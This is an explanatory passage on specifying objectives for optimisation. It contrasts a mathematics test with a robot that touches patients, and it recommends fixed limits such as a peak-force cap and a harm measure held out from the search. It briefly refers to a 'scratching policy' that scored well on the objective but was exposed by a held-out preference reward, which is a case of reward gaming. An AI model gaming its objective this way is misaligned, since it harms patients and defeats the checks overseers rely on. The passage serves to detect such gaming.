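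The case for acceptance is convincing when the score covers everything that matters, which is more likely for a mathematics test than for a robot touching a patient. For the robot, the designer should write down the exchange rates or limits in F before the search starts, including a limit on peak force. Keeping one measure of harm out of the search also helps. The preference-based reward could expose the scratching policy because no search had used it to choose candidates. If the designer adds that measure to the score after a failure, the next search needs a new measure to hold out.
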